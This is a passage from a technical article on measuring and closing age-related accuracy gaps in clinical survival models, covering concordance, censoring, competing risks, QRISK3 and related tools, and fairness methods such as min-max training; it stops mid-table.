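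The low figure of 53% still matters because it concerns younger people who will die sooner than an older person with a higher score. A better blood test could help by identifying more of these younger people, without harming anyone else. Shifting the scores by age would help them only by misranking more of the older people who die first. A cross-group gap by age is therefore a good reason to look for more information about high-risk younger patients, but a poor target for a training penalty.

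How much harm the gap does also depends on what a place in the ranking is worth. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit to group a as

U(a) = α C(a, b) + β C(b, a)

where α is the value of being correctly ranked ahead and β the value of being correctly ranked behind. Being behind can be a benefit if it spares a patient an unnecessary colonoscopy. With two groups, the difference in benefit is U(a) − U(b) = (α − β)(C(a, b) − C(b, a)). It vanishes if both kinds of correct ranking are equally valuable, however far apart the two figures are. In a queue for scarce treatment, α is probably much larger. Wang and colleagues add that cross-group ranking matters less when everyone eligible can have the treatment, since patients then do not compete.

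### When patients leave the study

The examples so far assume that researchers see every death. Real studies end while many patients are still alive, and more of the survivors are young. This imbalance alone can create an accuracy gap between age groups.

In the artificial population, the ideal model has a concordance imparity of zero if the study follows everyone until death. If the study stops at five years, only pairs with at least one death by then are comparable. That leaves 39% of the pairs of two younger people, 71% of the mixed pairs and 86% of the pairs of two older people. Mixed pairs, which the model orders better, then make up 64% of the younger group's comparisons but only 45% of the older group's. The model and the patients are the same, but the concordance fraction becomes 0.69 for the younger group and 0.64 for the older group, and the imparity rises to 0.06.

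Mean absolute error has a different problem, because it requires a known time of death. If researchers leave out people who were alive at five years, the ideal model's error appears to be 11.5 years for the younger group and 1.7 years for the older. A model that predicted death after 2.3 years for every younger person would reduce that group's apparent error to about 1.2 years, although most people in the group live more than 13 years. Other versions of the measure estimate the missing times of death, but their results depend on how good those estimates are.

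Older patients may also drop out of the study more often, for instance because they move to a nursing home. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that standard software calculates the usual censoring weights from one dropout curve for all patients, which is valid only if dropout is unrelated to patients' characteristics.

Suppose 40% of the older group leave the study of the artificial population just after it starts, and nobody else leaves. Overall, 80% of people stay, so the standard correction counts each remaining person as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. For every 100 older people at the start, the 60 who stay count as only 75, while 100 younger people count as 125. The table shows the ideal model's 5-year Brier score under each correction, calculated by dividing by the number of people who enrolled.

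| Correction | Below 65 | Above 65 |
|---|---|---|
| One dropout curve for everyone | 0.215 | 0.174 |
| A separate dropout curve for each age group | 0.172 | 0.233 |

The second row gives the true scores. The standard correction reverses the comparison and makes younger people look worse served.

Wang and colleagues use separate dropout curves for their concordance figures. Researchers can tell who died first in a pair only if both patients were still in the study at the time of that death. If K_a(t) and K_b(t) are the shares of the two groups still in the study at time t, a pair with its first death at t gets the weight

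1 / [K_a(t) K_b(t)]

If 90% of younger patients and 60% of older ones remain in follow-up at three years, a pair with one patient from each group and a death at that point counts as 1/(0.9 × 0.6) = 1.85 pairs, and a pair of two older patients counts as 1/(0.6 × 0.6) = 2.78. The weights cannot account for pairs in which both patients outlive the study, so the index covers only deaths up to a chosen time.

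Separate curves are enough only if dropout within each age group is unrelated to survival. If frail 80-year-olds leave more often than robust ones, weighting by age group will not correct the score. Lillelund and colleagues simulated dropout that depends on survival in ways the recorded characteristics do not explain. They fitted the same kind of Cox model each time and compared the reported scores with the true ones, which they could calculate from the simulated survival times. With the strongest dependence, the model's true Brier score, averaged over time, was 0.245, compared with 0.090 when dropout was random. The reported scores became less accurate as the dependence grew, and could improve while the model was getting worse. No generally accepted measure avoids this problem.

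Deaths from other causes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model predicts death from heart disease, and the hazard of dying from it is 0.04 a year in both age groups. The hazard of dying from something else is 0.01 a year for younger people and 0.16 for older people. Many researchers treat those other deaths as censoring, as if the patients had left the study. This gives both groups a 33% risk of dying from heart disease within ten years. In fact, 31% of younger people and 17% of older people do, because so many older people die of something else first.

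*Competing Risks* reports that treating other deaths as censoring can distort risk estimates more for one group than another, even if the data contain no bias. An accuracy check that treats these deaths the same way will not reveal the error. It estimates the observed risk as 33% in both groups, so the model appears well calibrated.

### How much of a gap is chance

The experiment by Sonabend and colleagues on 29 datasets is the broadest test of whether accuracy gaps reveal bad data, but its design limits what we can conclude from it about age. They split each dataset into random halves, so the two groups did not differ in true survival, and fitted a separate model to each half. The experiment shows how accuracy gaps respond to damaged data when the groups are otherwise alike, but not how to distinguish damaged data from a real difference in survival.

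The random halves give an estimate of how much accuracy varies by chance. Before any damage, their concordance indices differed by 0.034 on average, and their improvements in Brier score over baseline differed by about 0.05. Age gaps of this size in a dataset of similar size may be due to chance.

The measures also differed in what they detected. The table shows the average gap between the halves as Sonabend and colleagues removed a growing share of the patients from one half.

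| Measure | None removed | Half removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| Ratio of actual to predicted deaths | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.270 |
| Log-likelihood of the recorded deaths, relative to a baseline | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.086 |

The concordance gap hardly moved until most of the group was missing, so a small gap does not show that a study included enough older patients. The log-likelihood score, which depends on the probability the model gave each death at the time it happened, responded sooner. But it rose only from 0.017 to 0.019 when Sonabend and colleagues shuffled patients' characteristics instead of removing patients, so a hospital that relied on this score alone would miss that kind of damage.

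Some of the growth in the table is probably noise, because removing patients also left fewer people to test the model on, and small groups give less stable scores. The smallest dataset had 167 patients, so removing 90% of one half left about eight in that half. Studies that compare a few people above 85 with many younger ones have the same problem.

In Hu and Chen's FLC experiments, imparity by age fell from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points, averaged over ten runs. All ten runs used the same test set of about 1,575 people, so the spread between runs does not show how much the results would vary with different test people. The difference is probably too small to matter in another sample.

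A better approach is to recalculate the gap on many random resamples of the test patients. *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) proposes this for calibration. The method subtracts one group's calibration score from the other's in each resample. If nearly all the differences have the same sign, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the sign shows which group has the worse calibration.

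### Where to divide the ages

Hu and Chen split patients at 65 in all three of their datasets, although these cover very different populations. Most people in the United States become eligible for Medicare at 65, but survival does not change suddenly at that age.

The choice of cut can change the result. Suppose a population has equal numbers of people in their fifties, sixties, seventies, eighties and nineties, with 5-year survival of 95%, 90%, 75%, 45% and 15%. A model that knows these probabilities has the following Brier scores:

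| Cut at age | Below the cut | Above the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.048 | 0.163 |
| 70 | 0.069 | 0.188 |
| 80 | 0.108 | 0.188 |
| 90 | 0.143 | 0.128 |

When the groups are split at age 70, the older group's score is nearly three times the younger group's, but when they are split at 90, the younger group looks slightly worse served. The split at 90 puts people in their eighties, whose survival is hardest to predict, in the younger group.

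The age cutoff also affects concordance, because ranking is easier in a more varied group. In the artificial population, the ideal model's concordance is 0.5 within each age group but 0.65 in the two groups combined. If a study of adults above 50 splits them at 65, the older group may span 30 years of age and the younger only 15. A model that includes age could then rank the older group better simply because their ages differ more.

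Zhang and Weiss's automatic rule for choosing the age cutoff may hide the ages at which a model performs badly, because it tends to select cutoffs with a small accuracy gap between the younger and older groups. Plotting accuracy against age, with confidence intervals, removes the need to choose a single cutoff. Several narrow age bands would also work if each has enough patients, and researchers should choose the bands before seeing the results.

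### Which measure suits which question

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025. About 72% did not fully match their accuracy measures to their stated aims or justify their assumptions about censoring. The most common mistake was reporting only a concordance index when the aim was to predict times or probabilities. Lillelund and colleagues recommend choosing measures according to the model's purpose, which also works for comparing age groups.

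| Question | Suitable measure | What to watch for with age |
|---|---|---|
| Can patients of each age trust the probability they are told? | Calibration within each age band, at the time that matters for the decision | Treat deaths from other causes as deaths |
| How far off is a predicted survival time? | Mean absolute error, in years or as a proportion | Longer-lived groups have larger errors in years |
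| Does the model know much about individuals beyond their age group? | Improvement in the Brier score over the group's own average curve | A low figure may mean that no better information exists |
| Does the model rank patients of similar age correctly? | Within-group concordance | Use bands of similar width |
| Who wrongly waits behind whom in a shared queue? | Both cross-group figures | They differ even for an ideal model |

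Concordance imparity is not in the table because it combines the last two questions in proportions that depend on group sizes and study length. If a hospital can make only one comparison and its doctors act on predicted probabilities, calibration by age is the best choice, since an ideal model is calibrated at every age and time horizon. Also measuring concordance within each age group would reveal a model that is calibrated only because it gives every older patient the same average risk.

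## How accuracy differs by age in clinical models, and why

Clinical models usually rank older patients by risk less accurately than younger ones, and some also overestimate older patients' risk. The evidence comes mainly from studies that test a model separately in several age bands. Developers could correct some of these faults, but part of the difference in accuracy would remain whatever model they used.

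### Ranking within age bands

The largest such study tested QRISK3, which doctors in England and Wales use to estimate a person's risk of developing heart disease or having a stroke within ten years. Guidelines there recommended statins from a risk of 10% at the time. The study, *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022), used the records of about 968,000 people aged 25 to 84 with no history of these diseases and no earlier statin treatment. The table gives QRISK3's concordance index.

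| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |

QRISK3's accuracy for women aged 75 to 84 is closer to that of guessing than to its accuracy for women of all ages. Sampling error explains little of this gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the older women is narrow (0.604 to 0.622).

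Tools made for older people do not rank them by risk much better. The European model in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* draws on 677,684 people and covers ages 40 to 69. *SCORE2-OP risk prediction algorithms* (de Vries, Cooney and colleagues, 2021) presents a separate version for people above 70, fitted to 28,503 Norwegians aged 65 or over. This version, SCORE2-OP, predicts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths over five or ten years. Its concordance index was between 0.63 and 0.67 on 338,615 people from other studies. In *Stroke risk in older British men*, four tools scored between 0.63 and 0.66 for strokes within ten years among men aged 60 to 79.

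Models that predict death start with higher accuracy but also lose it with age. Two studies from 2026 report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction*, a model for deaths within 30 days in intensive care patients had an AUC of 0.955 at ages 18 to 49 and 0.853 at 80 or over. In *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality*, a model for deaths within a year among people with kidney disease had AUCs of 0.902 and 0.808 in the same two age groups.

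### Why the index is higher across all ages

QRISK3's index is higher for all women together than for any single age band because many of the pairs used to calculate it contain women of very different ages. If both women were in the same age band in a third of the pairs, and QRISK3 ordered 70% of those pairs correctly, it must have ordered about 94% of the others correctly to reach an overall index of 0.863. Most of the others are easy to order because a woman of 78 is far more likely to have a stroke in the next few years than a woman of 35.

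Age alone can produce a high concordance index. In an invented population with evenly spread ages, the hazard of an event rises by 8% with each year of age, and nothing else affects it. If the study follows everyone until the event, ranking people by age orders 78% of pairs correctly when ages range from 25 to 84, but only 62% within a 20-year band and 56% within a 10-year band.

The width of the age bands therefore affects the QRISK3 results, because the two younger bands span 20 years and the two older ones ten. For women, the largest fall in the index, from 0.708 to 0.641, comes where the bands become narrower and is about as large as the fall in the invented population. The index falls less between bands of equal width, from 0.765 to 0.708 in the younger pair and from 0.641 to 0.613 in the older pair. QRISK3 does rank older people less well, but the unequal bands make the difference look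 larger than it is.

The same effect appears between studies. *Prediction of individual lifetime cardiovascular risk and potential treatment benefit* reports an average concordance index of 0.795 for its model in studies that covered the model's full age range, and lower figures in studies with a narrower range. But the overall figure is not always higher than the figure for every age band. The intensive care model scored 0.897 for all ages, between its results for the youngest and oldest patients. Signs of acute illness probably matter more than age in intensive care, so age differences help less in ranking patients there.

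Researchers can remove most of age's contribution to a model's AUC by comparing only people of similar age. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, did this for Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of the language model GPT-2 to sequences of diagnoses. They trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict more than 1,000 diseases and death. For each disease, they calculated the AUC within each five-year age bracket from 50 to 80 and averaged the results.

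Delphi-2M's mean AUC over all diseases was 0.76, and its AUC for death was 0.97. The high figure for death is not very surprising, because a person's last recorded diagnosis is often the illness that kills them. For diseases predicted ten years ahead, the mean fell to 0.70. The predicted rates closely matched the observed ones in each five-year age bracket, but an AUC averaged over the brackets cannot show whether ranking gets worse from age 50 to 80. Shmatko and colleagues consider the model unreliable above 80, because UK Biobank has little follow-up at those ages.

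### Warnings at a fixed threshold

By another measure, models can appear to work better for the oldest patients. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models that Stanford's hospitals considered using to decide which patients should discuss their wishes for future care. One of them, the Epic End-of-Life Index, predicts the risk of death within a year. In primary care, they tested how well it worked when it flagged patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%.

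Waiting for actual deaths would have taken too long, so Lu and colleagues asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within two years. They counted "no" as a positive case.

| Age | Patients | Positive cases | Positive cases flagged | Deaths predicted within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 51 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 70–80 | 51 | 15 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 80–90 | 33 | 18 | 7 | 5.3 |
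| 90–100 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 5.9 |

The index flagged 13 of the 16 positive cases among people in their nineties, but only 2 of the 25 among people between 60 and 80. Much of this difference follows from the 15% threshold. The average predicted risk was about 2% in the youngest of these groups and 31% in the oldest, so few people in their sixties could reach the threshold. A perfectly calibrated model can show the same pattern, as the earlier two-level example did. With so few flagged, seriously ill patients in their sixties may miss a conversation that their doctor thinks they need.

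The index also predicted far fewer deaths than there were positive cases. This does not prove that it underestimated the risk of death, because the doctors were asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died within two years, and not being surprised by a death is different from expecting one. The groups are very small, even though the audit took 115 hours of staff time.

### Deaths from other causes

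QRISK3 overestimates the risk of heart disease and stroke in older people, partly because it treats deaths from other causes as censoring. If h is the hazard of the disease and g the hazard of dying from something else, and both are constant, the two calculations of risk by time t are

with other deaths treated as censoring: 1 − exp(−ht)

actual risk: h/(h + g) × [1 − exp(−(h + g)t)]

With h = 0.04 a year, as in the previous section's example, the first formula gives everyone a ten-year risk of 33%. The actual risk is 26% for a robust 80-year-old with g = 0.05 and 11% for a frail one with g = 0.30. Doctors who relied on the 33% figure would expect to prevent about three times as much disease in the frail patient as they actually could.

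Livingstone and colleagues built CRISK, a model that accounts for these deaths. It uses the Fine–Gray method, which keeps people who die of something else in the calculation even though they can no longer develop the disease. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have had a stroke and 200 have died of other causes, 700 remain. If 28 of them have a stroke in the following year, an ordinary model calculates a rate of 28/700, or 4%. The Fine–Gray method also counts the 200 who died, so it calculates 28/900, or 3.1%, which leads to the correct share of the original group who have a stroke.

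CRISK was better calibrated than QRISK3 in older people but still overestimated their risk. A second version, CRISK-CCI, added the Charlson index, which predicts death from a person's serious illnesses. This let the model distinguish, for example, a robust 80-year-old from a frail one, and its calibration in older women was excellent. At the 10% threshold, fewer people qualified for statins under CRISK-CCI than under QRISK3.

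CRISK-CCI's better calibration did not come with better ranking of patients by risk. The concordance index was 0.613 for QRISK3 and 0.616 for CRISK-CCI among women aged 75 to 84, and it fell from 0.590 to 0.570 among men of that age. The Charlson score mainly helps predict deaths from other causes, which probably does not raise the index.

A model can appear to underestimate or overestimate risk depending on how researchers count deaths from other causes. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* tested QFracture, a British tool for predicting broken bones. QFracture seemed to underestimate fracture risk, especially in older people, when the researchers ignored these deaths, but it considerably overestimated the risk in older age groups when they accounted for them.

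The Fine–Gray method does not guarantee good calibration in a new population. SCORE2-OP also uses it, but *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* (2025) found that the model predicted a ten-year risk of 14.0% for 4,626 French people with an average age of 76, compared with an observed risk of 10.6%. If treatment prevents a quarter of events, as Livingstone and colleagues assume for statins, doctors would expect to treat 28 people to prevent one event but would have to treat 38. Competing deaths cannot fully explain this difference. SCORE2-OP is calibrated to the average rates of large regions, and the people in this study may have been healthier than average.

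This problem affects models that predict kidney failure, admission to a nursing home or death from one particular disease, but not models that predict death from any cause, because no other event can happen first and rule that out.

### Bias, variance and noise

Survival models for death still do worse in older patients, so there must be other causes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to separate them. They start from the best prediction that anyone could make from the recorded variables, and divide a model's error in each group into three parts:

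- Noise is the error that remains even with this best prediction.
- Bias is the error that comes from a systematic difference between the model's predictions and the best one. It has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of patients. Another sample would have produced somewhat different predictions.

For squared errors such as the Brier score, the three parts add up to the group's total error. The gap between two groups is therefore

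gap = | (N₁ − N₀) + (B₁ − B₀) + (V₁ − V₀) |

where N, B and V are the noise, bias and variance in each group. In the artificial population, noise is the Brier score of the ideal model. Developers who had few older patients to train on might overestimate that group's 5-year survival by 0.10 on average, and their predictions for it might vary between samples with a standard deviation of 0.10. For younger people, suppose the predictions are right on average and vary by only 0.03.

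| Part of the Brier score | Below 65 | Above 65 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.172 | 0.233 | 0.06 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.173 | 0.253 | 0.08 |

Better training could remove only a quarter of this gap. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it gets new information or predicts worse than the best possible model. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and only added error could cancel that difference. Equalizing the error here would mean raising the younger group's Brier score by 0.06, for example by predicting 53% survival instead of 78%. The proof covers the Brier score and misclassification rates, but not concordance.

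Each part calls for a different remedy.

| Cause of the gap | Part of the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few older patients in the training data | Variance | Recruit more older patients |
| A model that fits older patients badly, for instance by ignoring deaths from other causes | Bias | Use a more suitable model |
| Missing predictors, such as frailty | Noise | Measure them |
| Events that no available measurement could predict | Noise | None |

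To find out whether more patients would help, Chen and colleagues train the model on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to the error in each group:

error(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of patients from the group, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the level it approaches. With β = 0.5, quadrupling the number of patients halves the part of the error that more data can remove. If the older group's Brier score is 0.263 with 500 patients and 0.248 with 2,000, it is approaching 0.233, and recruiting more patients would not bring it below that level.

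The final level of error is hard to estimate from a limited sample, and it combines noise with any bias that more data would not remove. Chen and colleagues warn that noise is difficult to estimate when there are many variables. They suggest looking for clusters of similar patients in which the gap in accuracy is especially large, because a new measurement might help tell those patients apart. In their tests on intensive care patients, accuracy in predicting deaths among people with cancer varied by up to 20% between groups.

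### Age gaps in predictions from medical images

In *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of accuracy gaps in survival models that use medical images. Their test framework, FairTTE, covers three datasets, each with its own age cut-off. AREDS contains 129,708 photographs of the retina and records when patients develop late macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. MIMIC-CXR contains 269,360 chest X-rays and records deaths in hospital. ADNI contains 2,227 brain scans and records the onset of Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the gaps for DeepHit, with the Brier score averaged over time.

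| Dataset | Age cut-off | Brier gap by age | Concordance gap by age | Concordance gap by sex | Concordance gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREDS | 70 | 0.126 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.111 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 60 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| ADNI | 80 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.158 | not reported |

Pham and colleagues conclude that gaps are larger for age and race than for sex. That is true of concordance in the first two datasets, but on the brain scans the gap by sex was twice the gap by age. They found significant gaps in every setting, but their test compared results across models and settings. It therefore shows that the gaps do not depend on one choice of model, but it can't show whether they would appear in other patients. The largest gap by race, in AREDS, rests on very little evidence, because only 4,888 photographs came from non-white patients and about 39 of these were followed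 by late macular degeneration.

They also prove an upper limit on the gap, which is the sum of two quantities. The first is the lowest combined error that a single model of the chosen type could achieve on both groups. The second is how much more two such models can disagree with each other on one group than on the other. The limit is low if the groups' images are similar and relate to survival in the same way. A high limit allows a large gap but does not prove that there is one.

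From this analysis they identify five ways in which the data can differ between groups:

- what the images look like
- how much the images reveal about the time of the event
- how much the images reveal about whether a patient is censored
- how the event times are distributed
- what share of patients is censored

Settings with larger differences tended to have larger accuracy gaps. The second difference is closest to unequal noise. If a brain scan gives less information about when an 85-year-old will develop Alzheimer's disease than about when a 70-year-old will, even the best model will be less accurate for the older patient.

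Pham and colleagues call all five differences sources of bias, which is misleading when the groups differ in age. In MIMIC-CXR, 77% of the images from younger patients are censored, compared with 52% of those from older patients, partly because older patients die more often. They assume that any influence of age on the outcome is unfair, although they acknowledge that some influences are medically meaningful. They also leave out deaths from other causes, which could matter in AREDS and ADNI.

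They then tried five existing methods for reducing gaps, including Hu and Chen's. On the brain scans, all five narrowed the concordance gap between age groups, by 18% to 66%. On the chest X-rays, four narrowed it by 10% to 22%, but every method slightly lowered overall concordance. On the retinal photographs, where the gap was already small, three methods widened it. Across all datasets and groups, no method was significantly better than plain DeepHit. Narrowing one gap could also widen another. On the X-rays, Hu and Chen's method reduced the concordance gap between age groups by 18% but increased the Brier gap by 58%.

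Pretraining the models on large collections of ordinary images and videos improved accuracy, especially on the small set of brain scans, but usually did not reduce the gaps.

Pham and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift, when a model is used on patients who differ from those in its training data. They damaged one group's training data and tested the models on undamaged data. Their main results compare men and women on the chest X-rays. Errors in the event times mainly worsened the Brier score, false censoring labels mainly worsened ranking, and noise in the images worsened both. The effect on fairness was mixed. Sometimes the gap between the groups shrank because the damage hurt the other group just as much or more, so a hospital that monitored only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

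### Which gaps could close

Models that ignore other causes of death overestimate risk in older people, but developers can correct this. CRISK-CCI largely corrected it in older women, using information that general practices already hold.

The weak ranking of older people by cardiovascular models is harder to explain, but the main cause is probably noise, meaning that blood pressure, cholesterol and similar variables do not show which older people will fall ill first. A shortage of patients is an unlikely cause, since Livingstone and colleagues fitted their models to more than 1.9 million people and still got about the same ranking as QRISK3. A poor fit is more plausible. De Vries and colleagues point out that the usual risk factors are less closely related to heart disease in old age, so a model that gives them the same weight at 45 and 80 will be wrong for at least one age. But QRISK3 and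 SCORE2-OP both let these weights change with age, and neither ranks older people well, even though SCORE2-OP's developers fitted it only to older people.

New measurements could reduce this noise. Delphi-2M uses a person's whole history of diagnoses, yet a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better. The cardiovascular models may lack an equally useful measurement, such as a good test of frailty. Missing data may also make them less accurate. Livingstone and colleagues had no cholesterol ratio for 85% of people and had to estimate it. But in the 2026 intensive care study, adding early radiology reports and heart tracings did not measurably improve predictions of death.

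Training on more patients would probably improve accuracy most at the highest ages. *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* (2025) notes that the Pooled Cohort Equations, used in the American statin guidelines, drew on few people above 70. UK Biobank has few people above 80. A model's errors at these ages may come from a lack of examples, even if older patients' outcomes are inherently no harder to predict.

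Some of the accuracy gap would remain even if doctors could measure everything relevant. If two 85-year-olds have hazards of death of 0.10 and 0.15 a year, a model that predicts both hazards exactly will still correctly identify who dies first only 60% of the time. It would be right 75% of the time if one hazard were three times the other. A healthy 50-year-old and one with cancer often differ by that much, but such differences may be rarer among 85-year-olds, nearly all of whom have a high risk. A hospital cannot tell from its existing records how much of the gap better measurement would remove. It can only measure something new, such as walking speed or grip strength, and check whether predictions for its older patients improve.

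## Closing an accuracy gap without making a group worse off

If a hospital starts measuring walking speed, its model may predict better for older patients without getting worse for younger ones. But a developer can also close an accuracy gap by making the model worse for the group it predicts more accurately. Both changes shrink the gap, so no one can tell from the gap alone which one was made.

### The levelling-down objection

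Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down for equality that comes from making the better-served group worse off. They object to losses that do nothing for the other group. Moving a specialist from one hospital clinic to another is not levelling down, whether or not it is justified, because the second clinic's patients benefit.

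Their example is a model that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Recall is the share of future cancers that the model flags. Suppose it is 60% for Black patients and 80% for white patients. The developers can label more borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Suppose this raises recall for Black patients to 70%, and any further increase would cause too many false alarms. The developers could close the remaining ten-point gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk. Of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, ten more would then go without follow-up, and no Black patient would be better off.

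Few developers would knowingly make one group worse off to close an accuracy gap, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the usual way of choosing a model has this effect. A requirement of equal recall does not specify what the recall should be, so 0% in both groups meets it as well as 100%. Developers therefore pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and changing borderline labels reduces accuracy the least. Switching the label from "low risk" to "high risk" for a patient with a 45% risk lowers the chance that it is correct from 55% to 45%. For a patient with a 20% risk, the same switch lowers it from 80% to 20%. Changing borderline labels in both groups until their recall meets in the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-served group's recall to the level of the other group.

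Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. Both toolkits closed gaps between men and women partly by lowering the figures of the group that was ahead. They also cite image recognition tests by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods reduced the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group. A results table that listed only the gap would make these results look like progress. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore accept gaps as a warning sign but not as a target for choosing a model.

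The objection is especially strong for age. As the previous section explained, the best possible model can equalize Brier scores only by using new information or predicting worse. A strict rule might still push developers to collect better data, but if no new measurement would help, they can comply only by making the younger group's predictions worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues looked for justifications of levelling down in philosophy and equality law, and concluded that it can rarely be justified in practice.

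One proposal, called levelling up, is to set a minimum standard for each group, such as a recall of at least 75%, with no upper limit. A single minimum for all ages would be hard to set, though. QRISK3, the heart disease and stroke model, has a concordance index of about 0.6 at ages 75 to 84 and about 0.7 at 45 to 64. A minimum of 0.65 would be too high for QRISK3 to meet in the older group and would require no improvement in the younger one.

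### Minimising the error of the worst-served group

Another option is to choose the model with the lowest worst-group error, which is a model's error in the group where it is least accurate. Researchers call this min-max fairness. The table compares three invented models by their Brier scores in two equally sized age groups.

| Model | Below 65 | Above 65 | Average | Gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
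| A | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.205 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.26 |

Model C has equal error across groups, but every group does worse under it than under A or B. Ordinary training, which minimises average error, would lead to A, while minimising worst-group error leads to B.

Choosing B over A raises the younger group's error by 0.03 but lowers the older group's by 0.02, so it is not levelling down. However, the rule would not distinguish B from a fourth model with an error of 0.23 in both groups, because the two have the same worst-group error, even though the fourth model is much worse for younger patients. A developer who wants to avoid levelling down therefore also needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the model with the lowest error for the other group.

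Minimising worst-group error would also accept the ideal model for the artificial population, even though that model fails a test of equal Brier scores, as shown earlier. No model with the same information can score below 0.233 for the older group, so the ideal model has the lowest possible worst-group error. Which group is worst served still depends on the measure.

The ideal model uses age, and the result is much less attractive without it. Suppose a developer has to give everybody in the artificial population the same 5-year survival probability. Predicting 0.573 gives the lowest average error, with Brier scores of 0.214 below age 65 and 0.275 above. Predicting 0.5 gives the lowest worst-group error, with a score of 0.25 in both groups, but is no more informative to patients than a coin toss. Moving from 0.573 to 0.5 improves the older group's score by 0.025 and worsens the younger group's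 by 0.036.

This happens because most of the older group's error comes from chance, and the rule doesn't separate that error from the rest. One fix is to subtract each group's best achievable score from its error before comparing the groups. At a prediction of 0.573, both groups are 0.042 above their best score, so neither is served worse than the other and there is no reason to move the prediction to 0.5. But a hospital would have to estimate the best achievable score for each age group, which is difficult with real data.

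### Active sampling

*Fairness in Survival Outcome Prediction for Medical Treatments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, Rutgers University, 2024) argues for min-max fairness in cancer care. It rejects strictly equal error rates because they would make the model less useful to the groups it serves well. The paper holds that, with such high stakes, fairness work should improve predictions for diverse patients without harming some to benefit others.

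Developers can use active sampling to try to close an accuracy gap without making any group worse off. Usually, the developer checks the error in each group after every round of training and draws the next examples from the group with the highest error. If the model does badly on patients above 80 because it was trained on few of them, it will now be trained on them more often. No patient's label changes, and the younger patients stay in the data.

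On several public cancer datasets, Li and colleagues found that the method improved predictions for the disadvantaged group without harming the advantaged one, so overall performance rose too. This can only happen if ordinary training has left room for improvement. If the older group's error is mostly due to chance, active sampling would keep drawing older patients without reducing that error. A flexible model might lose little accuracy as a result, but a simple one could become worse for younger patients because it has to use the same weights for everybody.

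### Robust training without a list of groups

Active sampling requires a list of groups, and for age, somebody has to choose the cut-offs. Hu and Chen avoid specifying groups by using a version of distributionally robust optimisation that Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018. The developer chooses only α, the smallest share of the population that a subgroup can make up and still be considered. If α is 0.1, the aim is a low average error in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients, whether it consists of people above 75 or women with kidney disease.

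Training then works as follows:

1. Calculate the current model's loss for each patient, which is high if the patient's outcome was unlikely according to the model.
2. Consider different ways of weighting the patients. For each patient, subtract 1 from the weight, where 1 is the ordinary weight, and square the result. The average of these squares may not exceed (1/α − 1)².
3. Find the weighting that makes the average loss as high as possible.
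4. Adjust the model to reduce this worst-case loss, then start again.

At α = 0.5 the limit is 1, which is just enough for half of the patients to count double and the others not at all. For any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the patients, one of the permitted weightings counts only that subgroup. If the worst-case loss is low, the loss in each of these subgroups must therefore also be low.

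Nobody has to search through all the weightings, because the worst-case loss has a simpler form:

worst-case loss = the lowest value, over all cut-offs η, of C √(average of max(0, loss − η)²) + η

where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1). A patient whose loss is below the cut-off η adds nothing to the average. For the others, influence on the next adjustment is proportional to how far their loss exceeds the cut-off. Hu and Chen alternate between finding the best cut-off for the current model and improving the model for the current cut-off.

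The six invented patients from the first section illustrate the effect. In a Cox model, the loss for a patient who died is the negative log of the probability the model gave that this patient, among everyone still under observation, would be the one to die. Patients who left the study alive have a loss of zero.

| Patient | Age | Probability | Loss | Share of influence, ordinary training | Share of influence, α = 0.5 |
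|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 5/13 | 0.96 | 25% | 0% |
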